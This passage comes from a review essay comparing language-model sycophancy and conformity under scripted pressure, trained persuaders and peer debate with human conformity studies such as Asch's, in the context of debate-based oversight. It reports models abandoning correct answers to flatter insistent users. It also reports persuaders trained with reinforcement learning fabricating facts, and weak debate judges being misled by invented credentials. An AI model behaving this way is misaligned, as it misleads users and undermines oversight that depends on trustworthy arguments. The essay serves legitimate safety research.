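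*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on some problems in newer models and helps to explain it. The researchers asked a question neutrally, then had a scripted user insist on one answer for three turns. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off, then retested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning. Their main measure is adoption, the share of conversations that end with the model endorsing the user's answer, excluding those in which it endorsed that answer from the start.

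Some of the questions were logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, which pet each person owns. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model may need only one clue to refute this, or it may have to combine many. A solver program calculated the fewest clues needed to refute each false claim. The researchers also paired easy and hard questions about the same puzzle to keep the clues the same.

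With reasoning off, the models adopted the false claim in 6.4% of conversations when one clue could refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The rate was 1.3% for questions that a model could settle by recalling a fact. As more clues were needed, the rate often rose suddenly. For example, GLM-5.2 adopted 13.2% of the claims that took four clues to refute and 66.7% of those that took eight.

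These models mostly adopted the false claim on questions they rarely solved. Yang and colleagues checked how often each model had solved the same question at the start of its other conversations. On hard puzzle questions that a model usually solved, it adopted the false claim in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310). On those it rarely solved, it did so in 35.5% (114 of 321). The researchers call this second behaviour deference, because a model with no reliable answer of its own follows a user who sounds certain.

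At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 5 solved all of the hard puzzle questions it completed, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. The rate at which the models adopted false answers on these questions fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all the puzzles and systems of equations, neither model adopted a false answer in any of 1,196 conversations at this setting.

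The fall from 19.2% somewhat overstates Sonnet 5's improvement, because some of its replies on the largest problems exceeded the token limit and were left out of the results. In conversations that it completed under both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 points. The comparison also covers only two models. Still, it suggests a plausible explanation of how reasoning helps. Extra reasoning lets a model solve more problems, and a model that has solved a problem can check the user's claim against its own answer. If so, the protection should weaken on problems that remain too hard for the model to solve.

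Small models do far worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model lost 41.8% of its correct answers after one objection, and a Llama model lost 43.1%. When their first answer was wrong, the same kinds of objection led to the correct answer in only 12.5% of cases for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama.

### Questions without a right answer

A model can't derive the answer to a question of taste or value, so it has less to reason from. Zhao and colleagues found that their models were easier to persuade on contested claims than on exam questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the persuader had to move a model from the correct exam answer to a particular wrong one, while a model that supported or opposed a contested claim only had to become neutral.

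Yang and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of question. When a user pushed for a personal choice about their own wellbeing, the models, with reasoning off, ended up endorsing it in 77.0% of conversations. On contested policies the average was 13.1%, but it ranged from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of question to training, since taking sides on policy would break a rule of neutrality, while endorsing a personal choice would not. This is a reasonable guess, but they observed only the models' responses, not their training.

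Maximum reasoning had mixed effects on how often the models endorsed users' personal choices. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% without reasoning to 25.2% with it, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. The lower rate is not obviously better, because a user's choice about their own life is partly theirs to make. Most human annotators also disagreed with the grading models about two replies counted as endorsements, in which the model had told the user something like "it is your call, go ahead".

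A model also doesn't need visible reasoning to hold a position on such questions. In Huang and Zhang's test on moral vignettes, Anthropic's Opus 5 ran without visible reasoning and didn't change its verdicts when faced with a contrary opinion or a mild dispute, even where its own trial answers had been divided. Because the vignettes have no agreed answer, the test can't show whether Opus 5 had good grounds for keeping its verdicts.

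### When the persuader shows its reasoning

Reasoning can also help the persuader when the target sees it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on exam questions, reasoning models persuaded their targets about 21 percentage points more often when their messages included their thinking text. When the persuader thought without showing the text, average persuasion rates fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by only 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

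The researchers then replaced the thinking text with other material to find out what made it persuasive.

| Added to the persuader's argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking text | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

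Padding persuaded the targets almost as well as reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning, so most of the advantage of showing the reasoning seems to have come from length. Zhao and colleagues also varied length directly and found that longer messages were generally more persuasive. Content still had some effect, since thinking text from another model, which could conflict with the argument it accompanied, made persuasion less likely.

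The models tested were mostly small or older, and each target received a single message. Even so, the result supports the decisions by Kenton and colleagues (2026) to hide the debaters' reasoning and limit how much the critic could write.

Weaker targets were easier to persuade on the exam questions, but stronger persuaders did little or no better than weaker ones. This may be because the questions were easy or because the targets' weakness for long messages helped all persuaders. An opponent's skill may still matter in a debate, where the opponent can read the target's reply and adjust, which none of these persuaders could do.

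### Repetition and argument

None of the messages in the scripted tests gave evidence or reasoning about the particular question. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested both repeated pressure and argument on the same set of clinical exam questions. Both tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model without a reasoning mode, so the rates are a poor guide to current reasoning models, but the difference between the two kinds of pressure is more useful.

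In the repetition test, a user sent the same challenge for ten turns after GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Repeated message | Answer changed at least once | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 86.6% |
| Disagreement from a physician | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Disagreement from a senior physician | 8.3% | 94.0% |
| Claim that other physicians agree with the user | 15.7% | 86.1% |
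| A named wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.1% |

Bare disagreement caused the most changes, but GPT-4o usually went back to its first answer soon afterwards. Naming a wrong answer caused fewer changes, but they lasted longer. On average, the first change came between the fourth and sixth rounds, so a one-round test would miss it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, 84.0% of the final adoptions had appeared after the first push. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, so there may be no single number of rounds that is enough for every test.

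In the argument test, GPT-4o received one message that named a wrong answer. When the message offered no support, GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its correct answers. This rose to 31.2% when the message added a plausible but false clinical explanation, and to 38.7% when it also claimed professional authority. A single false explanation overturned about twice as many correct answers as ten rounds of insisting on a wrong answer. GPT-4o had written these explanations itself, without any optimisation, when the researchers told it that the wrong answer was correct and asked for a justification.

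True explanations were much more effective. When GPT-4o began with a wrong answer, a message with the right answer and a true explanation corrected it in 93.5% of 92 trials, compared with 19.6% without the explanation. The tests of true and false explanations used different questions, and the true explanations came from the dataset rather than from GPT-4o, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of truth. But it suggests that GPT-4o didn't simply accept any explanation it received.

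GPT-4o also did badly in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), where three turns of misleading appeals cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.9% to 27.3%, meaning it kept about 49% of its correct answers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which covered only questions it had first answered correctly, it averaged 91.3% over eight rounds of scripted objections. MMLU-Pro is a harder set of questions, which probably explains part of the gap.

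A newer model can also be sensitive to unsupported claims about who is speaking. Zhu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases and that the model had been wrong in all nine. Sonnet 5 then replaced 11.1% of its correct answers with the physician's wrong ones, compared with 1.6% without this history. The same claim raised the share of wrong answers that it corrected from 32.2% to 69.5%. Deferring to someone with a perfect record is sensible if the record is real, but Sonnet 5 had no way to check it, and a dishonest debater could invent one.

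GPT-4o also readily accepted support for its own answer. A message in which three physicians agreed on a specific wrong answer overturned 22.0% of its correct answers. When the message added that current clinical guidelines supported GPT-4o's original answer, this fell to 0.7%. GPT-4o would have appeared firm in a persuasion test, even though it was relying on one sentence that it had not checked against any guideline.

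### Persuaders trained to win

Researchers have also trained models to persuade, which brings the pressure closer to that of a debate, but the results so far concern beliefs and proposals more than correct answers. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. The average shift in a stubborn listener's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other.

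Both models also made up more facts. In test cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The rate of false information reached 0.73 when the listener in training was neutral and nearly 1 when it was stubborn. Training with a listener that is merely hard to persuade may therefore lead a persuader to make more false claims. This matters for debate training, where the judge's decisions determine the debaters' reward.

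Persuaders can also succeed against models they were not trained against. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) tested a persuader trained against Qwen3-14B. It won acceptance in 52% of its attempts against that model. Of two models it had not trained against, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 45% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 75%.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted no false answers to reasoning problems at maximum effort. The two results are compatible, because a model can accept a proposal without giving up a correct answer, and GPT-5.6 Luna also endorsed about 90% of users' personal choices under simple scripted pressure. Neither training study shows how often an optimised argument makes a reasoning model abandon a correct answer it can derive itself.

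### What a capable opponent would change

Scripted objections and optimised arguments test different abilities. An objection such as "Most people disagree" contains nothing about the problem, so a model can keep its answer by repeating its own work or ignoring the message. An argument contains claims that the model has to check, and a capable opponent can look for claims that take a lot of work to check. This could matter a great deal, since in Yang and colleagues' puzzles, models adopted a claim more often when refuting it required more clues, even though the scripted user gave no argument for it. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws no debater can feasibly locate, are an extreme version of the same problem.

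A poor score under scripted pressure is a clear warning for peer debate. A model that changes its answer because a user claims that most people disagree is likely to be unreliable when several peers really do disagree. A good score is weaker evidence, because the scripted messages give the model no reason to change its answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their eight messages do not include an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

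All of these tests may overstate how often a false argument would mislead a debate judge, because the target hears from only one side, as in consultancy. In a judged debate, the other debater can point to the clue that refutes a false claim, so the judge doesn't have to search for it. But scalable oversight deliberately uses judges that are weaker than the debaters, and such judges will often face questions they can't solve alone, which is when Yang and colleagues' models deferred most. Maximum reasoning removed the problem for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on puzzles that the extra reasoning allowed them to solve. A weak judge may be unable to solve its questions however long it reasons.

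In peer debate, any member may refute a false argument, but nobody is assigned to do so. *When collaboration fails* (2026) found that adding agents or rounds did not reliably reduce the influence of a persuasive adversary in the group.

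## How do human groups respond to argument and to majorities?

Researchers now test language models with many of the experimental designs that psychologists developed to study how people respond to a group that disagrees with them. The human results depend heavily on the task. When people make simple judgements without discussion, they go along with a unanimous but wrong majority about a third of the time. When a problem has an answer that someone can show to be right, discussion can make a group much more accurate than its members are alone, although some groups still agree on a wrong answer.

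### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, placed a male college student in a group of seven to nine people. The experimenter showed them a line and asked each person to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone except the student was working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that differed from the correct one by at least three quarters of an inch. The student heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

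People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a majority made mistakes in 36.8% of the trials in which the majority was wrong. About a quarter of them never yielded, and a few yielded almost every time. Because people judging alone made so few mistakes, the majority must have caused nearly all of the students' mistakes. The effect of peers is harder to isolate in models, since in Hao and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers even without peers.

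Asch then varied the number of people who opposed the student.

| Opponents | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Adding opponents beyond three made little difference, but students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave correct answers. A dissenter who gave wrong answers also reduced errors. Errors fell to 9% when the dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's, but fell by only about a third when the dissenter's wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's.

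Losing an ally could undo the benefit of having one. In one version, a partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 students never yielded to the majority. When he then joined the majority, the students yielded about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, also tested students who did not have to answer aloud. Each student arrived "late" and wrote down his answers while the others announced theirs. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the original rate. Only 14 students took part, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so their answers were not fully private.

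Prolonging the majority's pressure had little effect on how often people yielded. Asch gave 19 students 36 trials in which the majority was wrong, and they erred on 37.6% of them. They averaged 4.05 errors in the first 12 trials, 4.68 in the next 12 and 4.78 in the last 12, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most of the students who ever yielded did so by the second of these trials, and nobody who resisted for the first eight yielded later. By contrast, when Zhu, Pan and colleagues repeatedly challenged GPT-4o's answers to clinical questions, it first changed its answer between the fourth and sixth rounds on average.

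### How well the result has held up

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used Asch's exact materials and live confederates averaged 25%, well below his own figure. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in countries whose cultures emphasize the group over the individual, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

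A recent replication, *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), came closer to the original. It recruited 210 people at the University of Bern, 202 of whom gave usable data, and each answered alongside five confederates. The error rate was 33% when participants received only a fixed payment and 25% when they also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Across the six trials in which the majority was wrong, the error rate without the bonus ranged from 10% to 47%, so it varied more with the lines shown than with the bonus.

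The same participants also answered yes-or-no questions about politics. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates all said no. The average difference over five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and compare it with the 33% for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The 38 points combine the effects of pressure to say yes and pressure to say no, which cannot be separated because nobody answered the political questions alone.

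### Two reasons to follow a group

Asch interviewed his participants afterwards and found that some who yielded had concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, or thought that disagreeing would expose a defect in themselves. Some went along with the majority despite suspecting that its members were "sheep" following the first speaker.

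In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named two kinds of social influence, and psychologists still use their terms. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to other people's positive expectations, for example to win approval or avoid ridicule. A person can be subject to both at once.

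The distinction is closely related to the one between public compliance and private acceptance. A person who complies says what the group says while privately disagreeing, and a person who accepts has changed their mind. According to the open textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to acceptance. Bond and Smith cite a good deal of support for the view that Asch's participants were mostly complying, because the lines were easy to judge.

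Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by changing the social setting while keeping the lines the same. Their 101 participants were New York University students. Some sat with three confederates, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons while lights showed them false answers that supposedly came from three other participants. Each person faced a wrong majority 24 times.

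| Setting | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, anonymity reduced errors only modestly, though some participants had not realised that their answers were anonymous. Offering a pair of theatre tickets to each member of the most accurate groups more than doubled errors. Seven of the 15 people in that condition said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others. Franzen and Mader's payments to individuals reduced errors. Incentives therefore seem to help when they reward a person's own accuracy, and may do harm when they make people feel responsible to a group, although Deutsch and Gerard had few participants in each condition.

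In other conditions, participants wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. Average errors fell to between 1.4 and 2.5, even when the sheet was unsigned and participants knew they would throw it away. Writing on an erasable pad helped less. Deutsch and Gerard attribute these results to pressure to be consistent with oneself. Alternatively, having to write an answer may have made people look at the lines more carefully before the group could influence them.

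It is still uncertain how much privacy affects conformity. Bond and Smith expected to find less conformity when the majority could not learn a participant's answer, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments they analysed hid the answers, and those experiments also differed from the rest in other ways. Direct comparisons by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard both suggest that privacy reduces conformity, but they had very few participants.

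The difference between Asch's face-to-face setting and Deutsch and Gerard's partitions and lights matters for interpreting tests on models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Asch's design by writing a dialogue in which every earlier speaker gives the same wrong answer, then asking the model for its own. In the basic version, the earlier speakers give only their answers, so there is no eye contact or other social cue. This makes the test closer to Deutsch and Gerard's experiment than to Asch's.

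### Consistent minorities

Asch studied how a majority influences one person, but a minority can also influence a majority. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates who called the slides green. Teaching notes on the experiment report that the other four members answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the confederates said it for every slide, and 1.25% of the time when they said it for 24 of the 36 slides. The effect depended on the minority's consistency and was much smaller than the one Asch found.

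Moscovici and his colleagues argue that the minority also changed how people saw the slides, because participants classified colours differently in a later test. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested this further with afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after a slide disappears. Green and blue slides leave different afterimages, and most people don't know which colour to expect, so the answer would be hard to fake. The reported afterimages shifted when participants believed that the confederate represented a minority, which suggested a change in private perception. Attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed success, so it only weakly supports a general rule that minorities change minds while majorities only produce compliance.

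### Groups that can give reasons

Asch's confederates gave their answers without arguing for them, whereas people in a group discussion encounter reasons as well as social pressure. In an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Only 8% did so after reading information that contradicted their view. The study had just 58 participants, as Franzen and Mader note. It also can't show whether the discussion improved people's opinions, because the issue had no agreed answer.

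The Wason card task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, does have one. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule covers only vowels. Turning over the 4 can't show that the rule is false, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. Many people choose E alone or E and 4.

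Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each person had a 9% chance of being right and groups always adopted a correct member's answer, about 38% of groups of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% of groups of six would be expected to succeed. Some groups therefore probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at first. The size of this gain is uncertain because the study had only 20 groups and 32 people working alone.

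A correct group member might persuade the others with a good argument or just by sounding confident. To separate the two, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave individuals written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, with no signs of confidence. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, but hardly anyone with the right answer switched to a wrong one. GPT-4o gave up correct answers more often in Zhu, Pan and colleagues' test, where a single false explanation overturned 31.2% of them. However, that test used clinical questions that required specialist knowledge, while people who have solved a logic puzzle can check an argument for themselves.

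Groups do not always do as well as Moshman and Geil's. The DeliData collection contains online discussions of the Wason task by 500 groups of about four people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 of these discussions as a human benchmark for groups of models. Only 11% of the groups ended with every member choosing the right cards, and 13% ended in full agreement on wrong ones. The share of members with exactly the right answer still rose in 41% of groups and fell in only 4%, so discussion helped more often than it harmed. When Shao gave partial credit, 77% of groups improved.

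### How much support a correct answer needs

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues studied how many members must have the correct answer before a group adopts it. On some problems one is enough ("truth wins"), while on others a correct member usually needs at least one supporter ("truth-supported wins"). On questions of judgement, which have no demonstrable answer, groups tend to adopt the majority's view.

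The difference can be large. Suppose each member of a five-person group independently has a 30% chance of being right, and the group fails if too few members are right.

| Correct members needed | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|
| One | 83% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% |

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) connect these patterns to how easily a member can demonstrate the answer. For a demonstration to work, the group must share a system of ideas, such as the rules of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Mathematical problems often meet these conditions, and one correct member is then enough for the group to get the answer right. Vocabulary and general knowledge questions meet them less well, because a person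 who happens to know a fact may be unable to prove it. A second person who remembers the same fact provides the missing evidence.

In such cases, it is reasonable to treat the number of supporters as evidence, so a group that needs two correct members is not necessarily giving in to social pressure. The same applies to a model that changes its answer when a second peer agrees with the first.

### When the group never hears the evidence

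Even a group that judges arguments well can fail if its members do not share what they know. Suppose four people must choose between two candidates, one with eight strengths and the other with four. Every member knows all four strengths of the weaker candidate but only two strengths of the better one, with no overlap between members. Each member therefore sees four strengths for the weaker candidate and two for the better one. If they pooled their information, they would see that the better candidate has eight strengths to the other's four.

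In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student president. When every member received all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that no member saw all of his advantages, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did.

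Facts that more members know are more likely to come up in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Members also enter the discussion with a preference based on incomplete information and tend to mention the facts that support it. Hearing others repeat what they already know can then make them more confident without giving them new evidence.

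### What people bring to each round

People remember what happened in earlier rounds. Students in Asch's experiments reacted differently when a partner changed sides than when a partner left the room, although in both cases the student then faced the same majority alone. A stateless model would have access to that difference only if the protocol put the earlier rounds in its prompt.

Concern for their reputation can also make people more or less willing to conform. Some of Asch's students yielded to hide what they thought was a personal defect. Others came to believe that the majority was right but kept disagreeing because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Their answers understated the group's influence on their beliefs, while the answers of students who merely complied overstated it.

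Finally, people can stay silent. About a fifth of the participants in the DeliData groups that Shao analysed never posted a message, and the measured rate of agreement depends on how researchers count them. The share of groups that reached full consensus is 24% if a silent member's last recorded choice counts as their final answer, and 57% if only people who posted count. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, it is 51%. Peer debates between models usually require an answer from every model in every round, so silence in the human groups can account for some of the difference when models appear to agree more than people do.

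## Do groups of models follow the better argument or the majority?

Groups of models do both. A model tends to join the majority when it is unsure of its own answer and the group's answer looks plausible. It follows the better argument more often when it can check that argument itself. In some settings, models hardly change their answers. The evidence comes from tests that imitate Asch's experiments by using scripted peers, and from real exchanges between models.

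### Scripted majorities

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then answers it again after reading the answers of six scripted peers who all agree. The peers are right in one version and wrong in another.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers lost when peers were wrong |
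|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

The smallest Qwen model followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Most of the larger models were two or three times as likely to correct a wrong answer when their peers were right as to abandon a right answer when their peers were wrong. They may have recognised better answers. But a model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong alone, so it may change those answers more easily whether or not its peers are right.

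In two other versions, the peers first answer several earlier questions. Under the "Trust" protocol, they answer these correctly and then agree on a wrong answer to the final question. Under "Doubt", they answer the earlier questions wrongly and then agree on the right answer to the final one. Neither protocol reveals which earlier answers were correct. The largest models of five families lost an average of 23.5% of their right answers when the peers were wrong and had no history, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

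Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the Doubt figure measures something close to the opposite. A model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one under Doubt rejects the answer that it gave alone and that all six peers share. Llama3-70B did this with 69.9% of its right answers. BenchForm also compares just one answer given alone with one given among peers, so some of the switches in every version may be random.

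The models' own explanations did little to show why an answer had changed. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about such changes, Llama3-70B's responses acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found lower rates of conformity. They gave 12 open-weight models tasks ranging from line judgements to logical deduction, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they had to reason step by step first. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials, and without it the 13.3% average would fall to about 10.8%.

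### Plausible and implausible answers

Newer frontier models also shift towards a group's answer, but only if the answer is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences, each with a missing word that every model filled in 100 times. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often described the destruction of a rainforest as "relentless".

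The models then answered multiple-choice questions that asked them to choose between two words. They answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that a group of other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often. This repetition largely solves a problem in Hao and colleagues' study, where a single control answer might have changed by chance.

| Word the group chose over the model's favourite | Average shift towards it with ten participants |
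|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a different meaning | 0 points |

For words that the models often wrote themselves, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several words can fit the same blank, and a model may reasonably treat other people's choices as evidence about which fits best, so these figures are not error rates. They are consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that models give way most often where their own repeated answers are divided. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

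### Group size, allies and labels

The shift for words that the models often wrote themselves grew from 22 points with one other participant to 49 with ten. Nearly all of this growth had occurred by the fifth participant. Asch's results with people also levelled off, after three opponents.

Allies seem to matter much less to models than to people. One correct partner greatly reduced errors among Asch's students. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a correct peer made almost no difference if it carried the same group label as the majority. In BenchForm, removing the last dissenter made Llama3-70B much more likely to err, but under the Trust protocol, adding one dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's losses from about 30% to 39.9%. In the earlier studies that Soffer and colleagues review, correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct peer increased it in most models on multiple-choice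 questions.

Soffer and colleagues also found that models respond to labels that carry no information. Models told that they belonged to Group Blue adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when their peers were also Blue, and in 4.2% when their peers were Green. The researchers ran similar tests that labeled participants as AI or human, or by model family. Averaged over all three kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when an additional peer from that group gave the right answer, and 21.4% when the additional peer came from the other group, so a correct answer from the other group seems to have made models more likely to follow the wrong majority. With step-by-step reasoning, the three rates were 8.1%, 7.1% and 8.0%, in the same order.

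Joining the majority is not a mistake when a model has no other basis for choosing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) studied groups that had to choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the options were random letters and that each of 50 agents saw a list of everyone's current choice. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

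Here the more capable models followed the majority more strongly, while on BenchForm's reasoning questions the larger models were more independent. These results are compatible if a capable model uses the majority to break ties and relies on it less when it can work out the answer.

### Debates about logic puzzles

Peers in a real debate, unlike scripted ones, can respond to an argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three or four models solve puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are both knights, and Olivia, whose statement is therefore false, is a knave.

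Each model first solved the whole puzzle alone. The team then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model could revise its answer about that character's role. At the end, the team voted on each role.

| Characters in the puzzle | Puzzles solved by vote before debate | Puzzles solved by vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

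These gains are large, but peers may not account for all of them. The debate also made each model review the puzzle one character at a time, which might have helped a model working alone. Wu and colleagues varied six features of the debate, such as team size and the order in which the team discussed the characters, but did not test models revising their answers without peers.

The starting majority had a strong effect. Models that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right role in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%. In some of these cases, no model on the team may have had the right role, so the low rates may not be entirely due to models rejecting a correct teammate's argument.

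Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy. Teams that started without a clear majority also ended with 8.5 percentage points more of the roles correct, after adjustment for other factors. An even split may give each argument a better chance, because no side has the advantage of numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models followed good reasons by having another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments for soundness. Models that followed well-rated arguments ended with the right role more than 90% of the time, while those that did not were, with one exception, right less than 55% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since following sound arguments usually leads to right answers.

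Wu and colleagues also report a "strong model paradox". In the eight-character puzzles, GPT-5 mini's teammates ended with the right role 80% of the time when it gave a well-rated argument, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini gave one to its teammates. They conclude that weaker models struggle to judge the quality of an argument.

A simpler explanation is that the teams had different listeners. GPT-5 mini was arguing to Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, was arguing to Qwen-Flash and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result still supports the researchers' conclusion about weak listeners, but it does not show that strong models argue less persuasively.

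### Two debaters and no majority

In a debate between only two models, neither can be swayed by a majority. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) used this design with two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, they continued for up to four rounds, and either could change its answer.

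For one question, the models had to decide whether talent affects effort, given that both help people get into elite institutions and that their correlation among those admitted is −0.66. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was large. Qwen3 replied that selection had created the correlation, since an admitted person with less talent has usually made up for it with more effort. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this and changed its answer to no, which was correct.

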